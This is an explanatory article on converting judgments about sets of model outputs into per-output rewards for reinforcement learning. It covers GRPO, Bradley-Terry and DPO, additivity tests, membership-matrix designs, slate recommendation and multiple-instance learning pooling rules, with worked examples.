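# Turning judgments about sets of model outputs into rewards for single outputs

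## What a judgment about a set is, and what training needs

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, a person or a program gives it a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use the method on language models, image generators and simulated robots, and it usually needs a score for each output. But many judgments are about several outputs together, such as a judgment that a batch of answers contains a flaw somewhere, or that one collection of stories is more varied than another. Researchers have faced the problem of turning such judgments into scores for single outputs in at least three fields: multiple-instance learning (learning to label items when only groups of items carry labels), statistical models of rankings, and credit assignment, the branch of reinforcement learning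 that traces a shared result back to the actions behind it.

A request for a random digit from 0 to 9 is about the simplest case. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* that nobody has a reason to prefer a 3 to a 5. But if one set of ten answers is all 7s and another has a single 7 among a mix of other digits, the mixed set is closer to what the user asked for, even though its 7 is the same output as any 7 in the other set.

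Language models do badly at this task, though reading a single answer can't show it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model answered 7 in 97% of 200 calls that asked for a random integer from 1 to 10. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the answer probabilities directly instead of counting samples, and compared models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. In all 15 pairs, the tuned model spread probability less evenly across the answers.

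Wang and colleagues' other example is a request for a picture of "a software engineer". A picture of a woman is as good a response as a picture of a man, but a generator that draws forty men in a row has a skew that no single picture shows. They measure the spread with the Simpson diversity index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each category. Six pictures of men score 0, five men and one woman score about 0.28, and three of each score 0.5. Explicit instructions don't reliably fix the skew. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) had six language models each write 1,000 image prompts, in separate calls, describing a person in a coat. They specified that 49.5% of the people should be male. GPT-4o made 75.0% of them male, and Llama 4 Scout made 2.8% male.

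Sometimes people judge sets only because it saves time over judging each output. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface that sorts clips of simulated robots into clusters of similar movement. A person picks two clusters and marks the one closer to the desired behaviour. The software then draws pairs of clips, one from each cluster, and records a preference for each pair. In an expert evaluation, this yielded 86.7% more preferences than the usual method of judging one pair at a time. Here each clip has a quality of its own, because a robot that walks is doing better than one that has fallen over, whatever else is in the cluster.

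A set judgment may stand in for qualities of single outputs that nobody recorded, or it may concern a property that a single output cannot have, such as evenness.

### Terms

An output, or sample, is one complete response or behaviour that a model produces. The policy is the model treated as a probability distribution. For a prompt $x$, it gives each possible output $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. A reward is the number that training assigns to one output.

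A set is any collection of outputs that a judge considers together. Repeats count, so ten outputs of "7" make a set of ten (mathematicians would say "multiset"). A group is a set of outputs that all answer the same prompt. A batch is the collection that one training step processes or one reviewer receives, and it often spans many prompts. A cluster is a set whose members a person or an algorithm put together because they resemble each other. The literature uses these terms more loosely, and work on multiple-instance learning calls a set a "bag".

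A set is also noisy evidence about the policy that produced it. A fair source of digits produces ten different digits in ten draws only about once in 2,756 attempts, so a repeated digit in a small set is very weak evidence that the source is biased.

### Five forms of set judgment

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) surveys 141 papers and distinguishes absolute feedback, which concerns one target alone, from relative feedback, which compares several. A target can be a single action, a whole episode or a set of episodes, so the distinction also applies to judgments about sets. Labels, scores and target distributions are absolute feedback, while comparisons and rankings are relative.

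A label gives one verdict on the whole set. For example, a reviewer reads eight answers and reports that at least one contains a fabricated citation, without saying which. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that multiple-instance learning usually assumes a set is positive if and only if at least one member is positive. The reviewer's label fits this definition if "positive" means "flawed". *SafeMIL* (2025) adds the condition that the members have no order and do not depend on one another.

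In a comparison, the judge states that set A is better than set B. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two lists of five proposals for improving urban transport. One list covers buses, bicycles, car-free zones and footpaths, while the other stays mostly with technology and traffic management. Comparisons can also take almost no effort. In another experiment, they mark the responses of a 70-billion-parameter model as better than those of an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, without anyone having to read either set.

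A ranking puts the members of one set in order. For example, an editor receives four summaries and returns them as C, A, D, B. A ranking comes closer than the other forms to judging single outputs, but it is still relative, because the editor could return the same order whether all four summaries were excellent or useless.

A judgment can be a numerical score for the whole set. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of solutions by multiplying their average reward by a measure of how diverse their reasoning strategies are. If two of four solutions are correct and the diversity measure is 0.5, the set scores 0.25. If one of the wrong solutions had tried a new approach and raised diversity to 0.75, the set would score 0.375 with the same number of correct answers.

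Finally, the judge may specify a target distribution, or how often each outcome should occur. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small language model to flip a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Either reply is legitimate on its own, so only the frequencies can be wrong.

### What training consumes

Standard training methods take in a number for each output. The basic tool is the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the average reward rises:

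$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over outputs drawn from the policy. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that most increases the log-probability of output $y$, and the reward $r(x,y)$ scales it. In practice, the training program samples some outputs, multiplies each one's gradient by its reward, and averages the results.

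If all rewards are positive, this rule pushes up the probability of every sampled output, good or bad, and favors the good ones only by pushing them up more. Developers therefore subtract a baseline from the reward and call the result the advantage. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely, and outputs with a negative advantage become less likely. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the output it is applied to, because probabilities sum to one, so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's outputs.

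Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from the samples themselves. For each prompt it draws a group of $G$ outputs and sets

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If only the first of four attempts at a maths problem is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Arabi and colleagues omit this step, which does not change the sign of any advantage. The group mean includes the output's own reward, which multiplies the average update by $(G-1)/G$ without changing its direction, provided each reward depends only on its own output. If rewards also depend on the rest of the group, the direction may change. Arabi and colleagues show that, for the reward they designed, subtracting the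 mean adds a small bias, of order $1/G$, towards fewer distinct outcomes.

On maths problems a program can supply the reward by checking the answer. Where only people can assess quality, developers commonly train a reward model, a second network that predicts a score for each output, and they train it on comparisons between two outputs. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that the winner $y_w$ beats the loser $y_l$ is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

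$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the recorded comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the winner 2 and the loser 1, the predicted chance that the winner is preferred is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the chance falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Both depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to each score changes neither. The reward model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, which is harmless under GRPO because subtracting the group mean removes any constant.

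Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model. It replaces $r(x,y)$ with $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, where $\beta$ is a constant, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model.

In their standard forms, GRPO, the Bradley-Terry reward model and DPO all score one output at a time, although Wang and colleagues have extended DPO to groups of outputs.

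### Independent draws and jointly written items

The outputs in a set can come about in two ways, and they call for different treatment in training. In one, the developer sends the same prompt $n$ times and the model answers each time from scratch. The draws are independent, and the probability of the whole set is the product of the separate probabilities:

$$\pi(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

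In the other, the prompt asks for several items and the model writes them one after another in a single response. Each item then depends on those before it:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_m \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \pi(a_i \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

A model that answers 7 every time it is asked for one digit might still write a well-mixed list when asked for ten. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models on 15 distributions, asking for 1,000 numbers either in one response or in 1,000 separate calls. (They call the single response "batch generation", a different use of the word "batch".) With a single response, the median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions. With separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed on none. Both results are poor, but Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's ability, within one response, to adjust its next number to the ones it has already written.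 A well-mixed list is therefore weak evidence that answers from separate calls will be well spread.

Researchers have used both arrangements for medical diagnosis. In *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026), each output ends with one diagnosis, and the reward depends on how the whole group of outputs compares with the full list of diagnoses at the patient's next visit. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to write several distinct diagnoses in one response and reward it for the number that are correct. On a diagnostic dataset, they compared one such response, containing three diagnoses, with three independent responses from a model trained to give one answer. The combined response had higher coverage of the correct diagnoses (0.79 versus 0.62) and was a little over half as long, but the accuracy of a single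 chosen answer was lower (0.42 versus 0.50).

When a set consists of $n$ independent draws, training needs a separate reward for each draw. A jointly written set is a single output, so its set score is already a per-output reward that GRPO can use directly. The remaining difficulty is dividing credit among the answers within the response. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) samples several responses per prompt, each containing three answers, and compares the responses by their set scores. It applies each response's advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in that response, so a weak third answer gets the same advantage as a strong first answer.

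### One verdict, many outputs

When outputs are drawn independently, the judge returns one verdict but training needs $n$ numbers, one per output, and the verdict rarely determines them. Suppose a reviewer reports that a set of four answers contains a flaw. Fifteen patterns of flawed and sound answers fit that report, all except the one where every answer is sound. For eight answers, 255 patterns fit. If group A beats group B and each has four members, the verdict does not determine the result of any of the 16 possible match-ups between a member of A and a member of B. The best single output of the eight may well be in B. A score of 0.6 for a set of four can be split among its members in infinitely many ways, and the score may not be a sum at all.

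In the flaw example, a closer reading or more labels could show which answer is at fault. No single answer is at fault in the random-digit example. Training should make a 7 more likely when the model produces too few 7s and less likely when it produces too many, so the right reward for a 7 depends on how often the model produces the other digits.

Different ways of dividing one verdict can also train the model in opposite directions. For example, a set of four different outputs might receive a single score of 1. If the developer credits the whole score to the first output, GRPO gives that output an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. If the developer credits it to the fourth output instead, the first output's advantage is −0.25, and training makes that output less likely. An even split gives all four outputs the same reward, so every advantage is zero.

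## Deciding whether per-output rewards can carry the judgment, and which outputs to judge together

More verdicts can narrow down the possible per-output rewards only if each output has a fixed value. Outputs have fixed values when the set score is additive, meaning that it is the sum of its members' scores and each member's score stays the same whatever else is in the set.

### Testing for additivity

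Let $v(S)$ be the score of a set $S$. To test for additivity, pick two outputs $a$ and $b$ and any other members $S$, and compute

$$\Delta = v(S\cup\{a,b\}) - v(S\cup\{a\}) - v(S\cup\{b\}) + v(S)$$

This is what $b$ adds when $a$ is in the set, minus what $b$ adds when $a$ is not. If $\Delta$ is zero for every choice of $a$, $b$ and $S$, including repeated outputs, then the amount an output adds doesn't depend on what else is in the set, and that amount can serve as its reward.

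A total-quality score passes the test: if the other members total 10 points, $a$ is worth 3 and $b$ is worth 5, then $\Delta = 18 - 13 - 15 + 10 = 0$. A count of distinct ideas fails when $a$ and $b$ both propose bus lanes and there are no other members, because $\Delta = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. If $b$ had proposed cycle paths instead, $\Delta$ would have been $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$. A single zero is therefore weak evidence that a score passes, and the test should include outputs that resemble each other.

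Judges often score sets of only one size, so the test has to swap members instead of adding them. It checks whether replacing $c$ with $a$ changes the score by the same amount whether the other member is $b$ or $d$. A score that averages over members also needs the swap test, because it fails the addition test simply because its divisor changes with the size of the set. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, $\Delta$, which combines four scores, has a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging sixteen repetitions reduces that to half a point.

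Some scores that fail the test can still be written as sums of terms for single outputs and pairs. For example, the Simpson index of a set of $n$ outputs equals $2/n^2$ times the number of pairs whose members fall in different categories. The count of distinct ideas can't be written this way. With three copies of one idea, the single terms add up to 3 and each of the three pairs subtracts 1, which gives 0, but the true count is 1. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, similarly proves that no sum of single and pairwise terms reproduces the scores of order three or higher in a family of set scores based on how many answers are correct together.

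### Why a fixed reward cannot single out an even spread

If each output has a fixed reward $r(y)$, the policy's expected reward is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

This is linear in the probabilities. For the random-digit request, suppose that 7 has the highest reward. The best policy then always answers 7. If all ten digits have the same reward, every policy has the same expected reward, so a policy that always answers 7 does as well as one that spreads its answers evenly. An even spread can tie for best, but a fixed reward by itself can never make it the only best policy. The same is true of any target that gives two or more outputs a positive probability. (A penalty for moving away from a reference model adds a curved term and changes this conclusion.)

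Optimizing a score defined on sets can be equivalent to optimizing a per-output reward. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) point out that if the set score is the average reward of $n$ independent outputs, its expected value is the expected reward of one output. They use the term "set reinforcement learning" only for set scores for which no fixed per-output reward has the same expected value under every policy.

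For scores that ignore order, these are exactly the scores that fail the swap test. Suppose a policy answers $a$ with probability $p$ and $b$ otherwise, and a judge scores two draws. The expected set score is

$$p^2\,v(a,a) + 2p(1-p)\,v(a,b) + (1-p)^2\,v(b,b)$$

The coefficient of $p^2$ is $v(a,a) - 2v(a,b) + v(b,b)$, which is the swap test applied to $a$ and $b$. If it is not zero, the expected score is a curve in $p$, but a fixed reward can only produce a straight line. When the score counts distinct ideas and $a$ and $b$ contain different ones, the coefficient is $1 - 4 + 1 = -2$, so the expected score is $1 + 2p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$.

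### A reward that changes with the policy

A per-output reward with the right expected value does always exist if it may depend on the policy. Orney and colleagues define it as the expected set score given that $y$ is in the set:

$$g_\pi(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y_2,\dots,y_n\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(\{y,y_2,\dots,y_n\})\big]$$

In the two-idea example, $g(a) = 2 - p$ and $g(b) = 1 + p$. When $p = 0.7$, the rewards are 1.3 for $a$ and 1.7 for $b$, so training makes $b$ more likely. When $p = 0.3$, the two rewards are swapped. When $p = 0.5$, both are 1.5, so training favors neither output.

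The developer has to keep recomputing these rewards. If the developer stores the values from $p = 0.7$ and trains on them to the end, $b$ keeps its higher reward, so the policy ends up answering $b$ every time and the expected number of distinct ideas falls from 1.42 to 1. Recomputing the values at each step moves training in the right direction, because the gradient of the expected set score is $n$ times the ordinary policy gradient with $g$ as the reward. A fixed reward model that sees only the prompt and one output cannot supply $g$. Orney and colleagues instead estimate each output's advantage from the current samples by averaging the advantages of the sampled sets that contain it.

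### Recovering fixed values from overlapping sets

If the score is additive, we still have to find each output's value. Suppose a judge gives total scores to three pairs of outputs: 5 to $\{a,b\}$, 7 to $\{b,c\}$ and 6 to $\{a,c\}$. These scores add up to 18 and count each output twice, so the three outputs' values add up to 9. Subtracting a pair's score from 9 gives the value of the output missing from that pair, so $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $c = 4$.

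In general, write a membership matrix $M$ with one row per verdict and one column per output, and put a 1 wherever the set contains the output. Here

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M\begin{pmatrix}r_a\\r_b\\r_c\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5\\7\\6\end{pmatrix}$$

The verdicts determine every value if and only if $M$ has full column rank, meaning that any change to the values would change at least one verdict. Statisticians study the same condition in weighing problems, where a spring balance measures the total weight of several objects with some error. Graczyk (2012) states it for these problems in *Regular A-Optimal Spring Balance Weighing Designs*.

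Outputs that always appear together violate the condition. If $a$ and $b$ are in all the same sets, the verdicts determine only $a + b$, however many verdicts there are. Varying which outputs appear together is not always enough. Suppose a judge scores $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$, $\{c,d\}$ and $\{d,a\}$. No two outputs always appear together, yet adding 1 to $a$ and $c$ and subtracting 1 from $b$ and $d$ leaves all four scores unchanged. Scoring $\{a,c\}$ as well, or $a$ alone, would determine all four values.

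Such failures are common when people choose sets without a plan. *Combinatorial Patterns of D-Optimal Weighing Designs Using a Spring Balance* (Pena Pardo and Sarkar, 2021) describes a classroom exercise in which students are given four books and choose four subsets of them to weigh. Of the 1,365 possible choices, 425 leave the weight of at least one book undetermined.

### Noise and the size of sets

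Suppose every verdict has independent noise of variance $s$, whatever the size of the set. In the three-pair example, $a$ is half of $5 + 6 - 7$, so its estimate has variance $0.75s$, lower than the $s$ from judging each output once on its own. If the judge reports the mean of each pair instead of the sum, recovering the values requires doubling each verdict, which quadruples the variance to $3s$.

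Under GRPO, only differences between outputs matter, and $a - b$ has variance $2s$ with either the three pairs or single judgments, so the gain from summing pairs disappears. Larger designs can do better, such as Pena Pardo and Sarkar's design for seven items, which uses seven sets of four. The last row below comes from their matrices.

| Design, with one verdict per output | One value, from sums | Difference, from sums | One value, from means | Difference, from means |
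|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each output alone | $s$ | $2s$ | $s$ | $2s$ |
| Three outputs, in three pairs | $0.75s$ | $2s$ | $3s$ | $8s$ |
| Seven outputs, in seven sets of four | $0.44s$ | $s$ | $7s$ | $16s$ |

For sums, Graczyk shows that the total variance is lowest when each set holds half of the outputs, or just over half if their number is odd. For example, 12 verdicts on pairs drawn from four outputs can reduce the total variance to $0.83s$, compared with $1.33s$ if the judge scores each output alone three times.

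But this advice suits a spring balance, whose error doesn't depend on the load, better than a judge reading outputs. If the judge makes a separate error on each output and adds them up, the noise grows with the set, and the three pairs give a variance of $1.5s$ per value. A rating from 1 to 10 for a whole set is also closer to a mean than to a sum. For such ratings, the sets should be small, and judging outputs one at a time is more accurate per verdict if the judge can do it.

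### When each output appears only once

In training, a judge may see each output in only one set. With sets of four, there are then four unknown values for every verdict, so $M$ cannot have full column rank. The values can still be recovered if a shared model predicts each one from features of the output. Suppose an answer's value is $\alpha$ if it cites a source, plus $\beta$ if it answers the question directly. One set contains two answers that cite a source and one that is direct, and scores 5. Another contains one that cites a source and two that are direct, and scores 4. Then $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, regardless of which answers have which features. If $X$ is the matrix of features, recovery now requires $MX$ to have full column rank, so the sets must differ in their mix of features.

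*Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) studies how many examples a learner needs when they are divided at random into non-overlapping sets of size $k$ and the learner sees only the share of positive examples in each set. The number needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $k$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas earlier guarantees grew with $k^2$ or $k^3$. Since each set contains $k$ examples, the number of sets to judge stays roughly constant as $k$ grows. In the hardest case, a verdict on a set of eight is therefore about as informative as a verdict on one output, and judging sets saves effort only if a set takes less time to judge than a single output. These results assume that the reported shares are exact, which a hurried reviewer's estimates would not be.

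How the developer fits the model makes a large difference. One option is to compare the set's score with the average of the model's predictions for its members. A simpler option is broadcasting, which gives every member the set's own score as its target. *Learning from Aggregate responses* (2024) shows that broadcasting amounts to the first option plus a regularisation term. With squared error, the extra term is the variance of the predictions within the set:

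$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\bar v - f_i)^2 = (\bar v - \bar f)^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

Here $\bar v$ is the set's mean score, $f_i$ is the prediction for member $i$, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction. If one output deserves 1 and another 0, a model that predicts both correctly has no error under the first option but an error of 0.25 under broadcasting. Broadcasting therefore penalises the model for correctly predicting different scores for the two outputs.

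Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, compared fitting the set means with broadcasting on six standard regression datasets, using sets of four items. On power plant data, gradient-boosted trees had a mean squared error of 11.8 with a separate label for each item, 12.8 when they fitted the set means, and 170.1 with broadcasting. On all six datasets, fitting the means came much closer than broadcasting to the results from separate labels.

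### What some judgments leave undetermined

Zhang and colleagues also work out what can be learned from each kind of judgment with unlimited data. They assume that a verdict depends only on the true values of the set's members, and that these values are independent given the features. Many models may predict the verdicts equally well, and the paper calls these equivalent. Training can then find the right class of equivalent models, but not the right model within it.

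The model can recover the values completely from means of sets. Comparisons between two items determine the values only up to a constant, which GRPO removes. Judgments of similarity reveal less. If a reviewer says only whether two outputs belong to the same category, or which of two outputs is more like a third, the model can at best learn the categories without their names. Zhang and colleagues reached 98.8% accuracy on images of handwritten digits using pairwise similarity labels, but they needed a few individually labelled images to match each learned category to a digit.

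Because the categories are unnamed, a model might separate honest answers from evasive ones perfectly and still reward the evasive ones. The developer needs some direct labels to identify which category is which.

### Slates

Search engines and shops recover values from set scores on a large scale. A page of results is a "slate", and the company may record only one measure of satisfaction for the page, such as how long the user took to find something useful. Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation*, assume that the expected score of a slate $(s_1,\dots,s_\ell)$ for a query $x$ is additive over its positions:

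$$V(x,s) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\phi_x(j,s_j)$$

The value $\phi_x(j,s_j)$ depends on the item and its position, but not on the other items. With five positions and ten candidates per position, there are 50 such values but up to 100,000 slates. For $\ell$ positions and $m$ candidates per position, the data needed grows roughly with $\ell m$ instead of $m^\ell$.

The membership matrix never has full column rank here. Every slate fills each position once, so adding 1 to all the values in the first position and subtracting 1 from all those in the second changes no score. Swaminathan and colleagues use the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse that gives the smallest of the many solutions. The individual values are partly arbitrary, but the predicted score is correct for every slate that could have appeared in the data.

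They also trained a ranking model on the recovered values, using 10 million simulated slates with page-level scores. The first test used a standard additive measure of ranking quality that gives lower positions less weight. The model scored 0.421, the same kind of model trained on about 800,000 relevance judgments of single documents scored 0.438, and a random order scored 0.152.

A second measure is not additive, because a good result near the top reduces the value of those below it. The recovered values did slightly better on this measure than the single-document judgments (0.321 against 0.311), although a better training target might have helped the judgments. When Swaminathan and colleagues used the method to estimate slate scores on the same measure, the estimates were biased. Approximate additivity may therefore be good enough for training a ranking model even when it is too inaccurate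 for evaluating one. Assuming additivity is riskier when items strongly affect each other, which is the case that *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) addresses. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest adding terms for pairs of positions to capture effects such as diversity.

### Choosing which outputs to judge together

Random assignment protects against a problem that more data cannot fix. Suppose a batch from easy prompts has three long answers and one short one, and averages 8. A batch from hard prompts has one long answer and three short ones, and averages 4. A model that gives each type of answer a fixed value will assign 10 to long answers and 2 to short ones. But the averages would be the same if every answer to an easy prompt were worth 8 and every answer to a hard prompt were worth 4, regardless of length.

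*Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (Moon, 2025) proves that this problem is general. Group averages and the make-up of each group cannot determine even the sign of an individual-level difference without further assumptions, because the data are always consistent with everyone in a group having the group's average. In exam data from Rhode Island, the possible range for gaps in pass rates was very wide. The data also contradicted the assumption that students with the same characteristics have the same average pass rate in every district. For model outputs, the remedy is to form sets from answers to the same prompt, assign answers to sets at random, and group any answer that is reused with different answers.

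Grouping similar outputs can be more efficient than random assignment, but the best grouping depends on how the developer will fit the scores. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (Agarwal, Makhija and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for linear regression. In the broadcasting case, where each set has the label of one randomly chosen member, the error bound is lowest when the members have similar labels. If the developer fits set means instead, the bound is lowest when the averages of the sets' features spread evenly in all directions. Clustering items by their features approximates both groupings well, and random sets still give a reasonable bound when fitting means. But a cluster of near-identical outputs gives little information about which of them is better.

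Before collecting verdicts, the developer can build the membership matrix $M$ for the planned sets and compute its rank, or the rank of $MX$ if a shared model will predict the values. If the rank is too low, adding a few judgments of single outputs usually takes less work than redesigning the sets. Setting aside some verdicts for the additivity test is also useful, because neither rank check can detect whether an output's value depends on the other outputs in its set.

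The table below matches each form of judgment to a conversion method. *A Universal Unbiased Method for Classification from Aggregate Observations* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a general procedure for rules that turn category labels into a verdict on a set. It uses the current model to estimate how likely each label is for each member of the set, given the verdict, and weights the training loss by those probabilities. The Plackett-Luce model in the table treats a ranking as the result of repeatedly choosing the best remaining output.

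| Judgment | Aggregation rule | Conversion method | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Sum of fixed values | Least squares on the membership matrix | Nothing, if the matrix has full column rank |
| Score | Mean of fixed values | Fit the average prediction to the set's score | Nothing, under the same condition, but noise grows with set size |
| Score | Sum of values by position | Pseudoinverse regression | Constants that cancel between positions |
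| Score | Best or worst member | Credit based on the chance of changing the best or worst result | The values of members that did not affect the result |
| Score | Depends on the mix of members, as with diversity | Shared set score, or the score minus the score without the output, recomputed during training | No fixed values exist |
| Label | At least one member is positive | Multiple-instance learning | Which member is positive, unless a shared model can tell |
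| Label | Share of positive members | Fit the average predicted probability to the share | Nothing, if the sets differ enough in their features |
| Label | Two members belong to the same category | Likelihood of a match, plus a few direct labels | The names of the categories |
| Comparison of two sets | Sum or mean of fixed values | Bradley-Terry model on the sets' totals or means | A constant, if the sets are of equal size or the rule is a mean |
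| Ranking within a set | Each output has a fixed value | Plackett-Luce model | A constant |
| Ranking within a set | Values depend on the other outputs shown | Ranking model that takes the whole set as input | No fixed values exist |
| Target distribution | Frequencies of outcomes | Reward that depends on the policy's current frequencies | No fixed reward makes a mixed target the only optimum |

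## Labels on whole sets: choosing an aggregation rule and fitting it

Multiple-instance learning started with a drug-discovery problem in a 1997 paper by Dietterich and colleagues, according to *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning* (Peng and Zhang, 2019). A molecule can take many shapes, and it is active if at least one of them binds to the target. A laboratory can measure whether the molecule is active, but not which shape binds. A reviewer who reports that a set of answers contains a flaw, without saying which answer has it, gives the developer the same kind of data.

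Let $y_i = 1$ if output $i$ is flawed and $y_i = 0$ if it is sound. Under the standard assumption, the label of the set is

$$Y = \max(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

A "no flaw" label on a set of eight answers gives as much information as eight separate labels, because it means every answer is sound, but a "flaw" label doesn't identify which answers are flawed. The model has to infer that by comparing sets. For example, if answers that cite court cases appear in flawed sets but rarely in clean ones, the citations are probably the problem.

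### Matching the rule to the question

The model predicts the probability $p_i$ that output $i$ has the property, and a pooling function combines these predictions into a probability $\hat P$ for the set's label. The right function depends on what the judge was asked.

| Pooling rule | Prediction for the set | Judgment it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_i p_i$ | At least one output has the property, and outputs tend to have it together |
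| Noisy-OR | $1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$ | At least one output has the property, and outputs have it independently |
| Minimum | $\min_i p_i$ | Every output has the property |
| Mean | $\frac1n\sum_i p_i$ | The share of outputs with the property |
| Threshold count | $P\big(\sum_i y_i \ge k\big)$ | At least $k$ outputs have the property |
| Attention | $\psi\big(\sum_i a_i z_i\big)$ | A label whose rule nobody knows |

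The minimum and maximum rules are equivalent when the labels are reversed. "Every answer is sound" is the opposite of "at least one answer is flawed", so the lowest probability of being sound equals 1 minus the highest probability of being flawed.

In the attention row, $z_i$ is an embedding (a list of numbers that represents output $i$), $a_i$ is a weight that a small network computes from $z_i$, and $\psi$ is a classifier. The weights sum to 1, and the classifier's only input is the weighted average of the embeddings. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) introduced this rule.

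The threshold count looks expensive, because the number of patterns of flawed and sound outputs doubles with each output. Shukla, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning*, compute it exactly by adding one output at a time. If $P_i(m)$ is the probability that $m$ of the first $i$ outputs are flawed, then

$$P_i(m) = (1-p_i)\,P_{i-1}(m) + p_i\,P_{i-1}(m-1)$$

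For three answers with flaw probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives probabilities of 0.252, 0.514, 0.216 and 0.018 for zero, one, two and three flaws, so the probability of at least two is 0.234. Computing the list takes time proportional to the square of the set's size. The same list can be used for labels that mean "between two and five flaws". *Learning about individuals from group statistics* (Kück and de Freitas, 2005) mentions this type of rule as a generalisation of the standard assumption.

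Reviewers may apply different aggregation rules when the question is vague. Asked whether a batch of twenty answers is "acceptable", one reviewer may reject it for a single wrong date, while another lets two or three slips pass. The second reviewer is applying a threshold count. If the developer fits noisy-OR to that reviewer's labels, the fit treats all twenty answers in every accepted batch as sound, including the ones with slips. Asking "Does any answer contain a factual error?" is easier than working out the threshold afterwards.

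### Fitting the model

Training repeats the same few steps for each set. The model scores every output separately, the pooling function combines the scores, and the loss compares the result with the set's label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -Y\log \hat P - (1-Y)\log(1-\hat P)$$

The gradient then passes back through the pooling function to each output's score, and from there to the model's parameters:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial p_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \hat P}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat P}{\partial p_i}$$

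The second factor determines how much of the correction each output gets. The table below shows the gradients for the three answers with flaw probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training raises the predicted flaw probability when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive.

| Rule | $\hat P$ | Gradients if the label is "contains a flaw" | Gradients if the label is "no flaw" |
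|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.60 | −1.67, 0, 0 | 2.50, 0, 0 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.75 | −0.84, −0.48, −0.37 | 2.50, 1.43, 1.11 |
| Mean | 0.33 | −1, −1, −1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |

The maximum rule corrects only the top-scoring answer, while the mean corrects all three equally. Noisy-OR puts most of the correction on the answer most likely to be at fault and some on the others. For a clean set, its gradients are exactly those of three separate "sound" labels, so it uses all the information in a clean verdict, whereas the maximum ignores two of the three answers.

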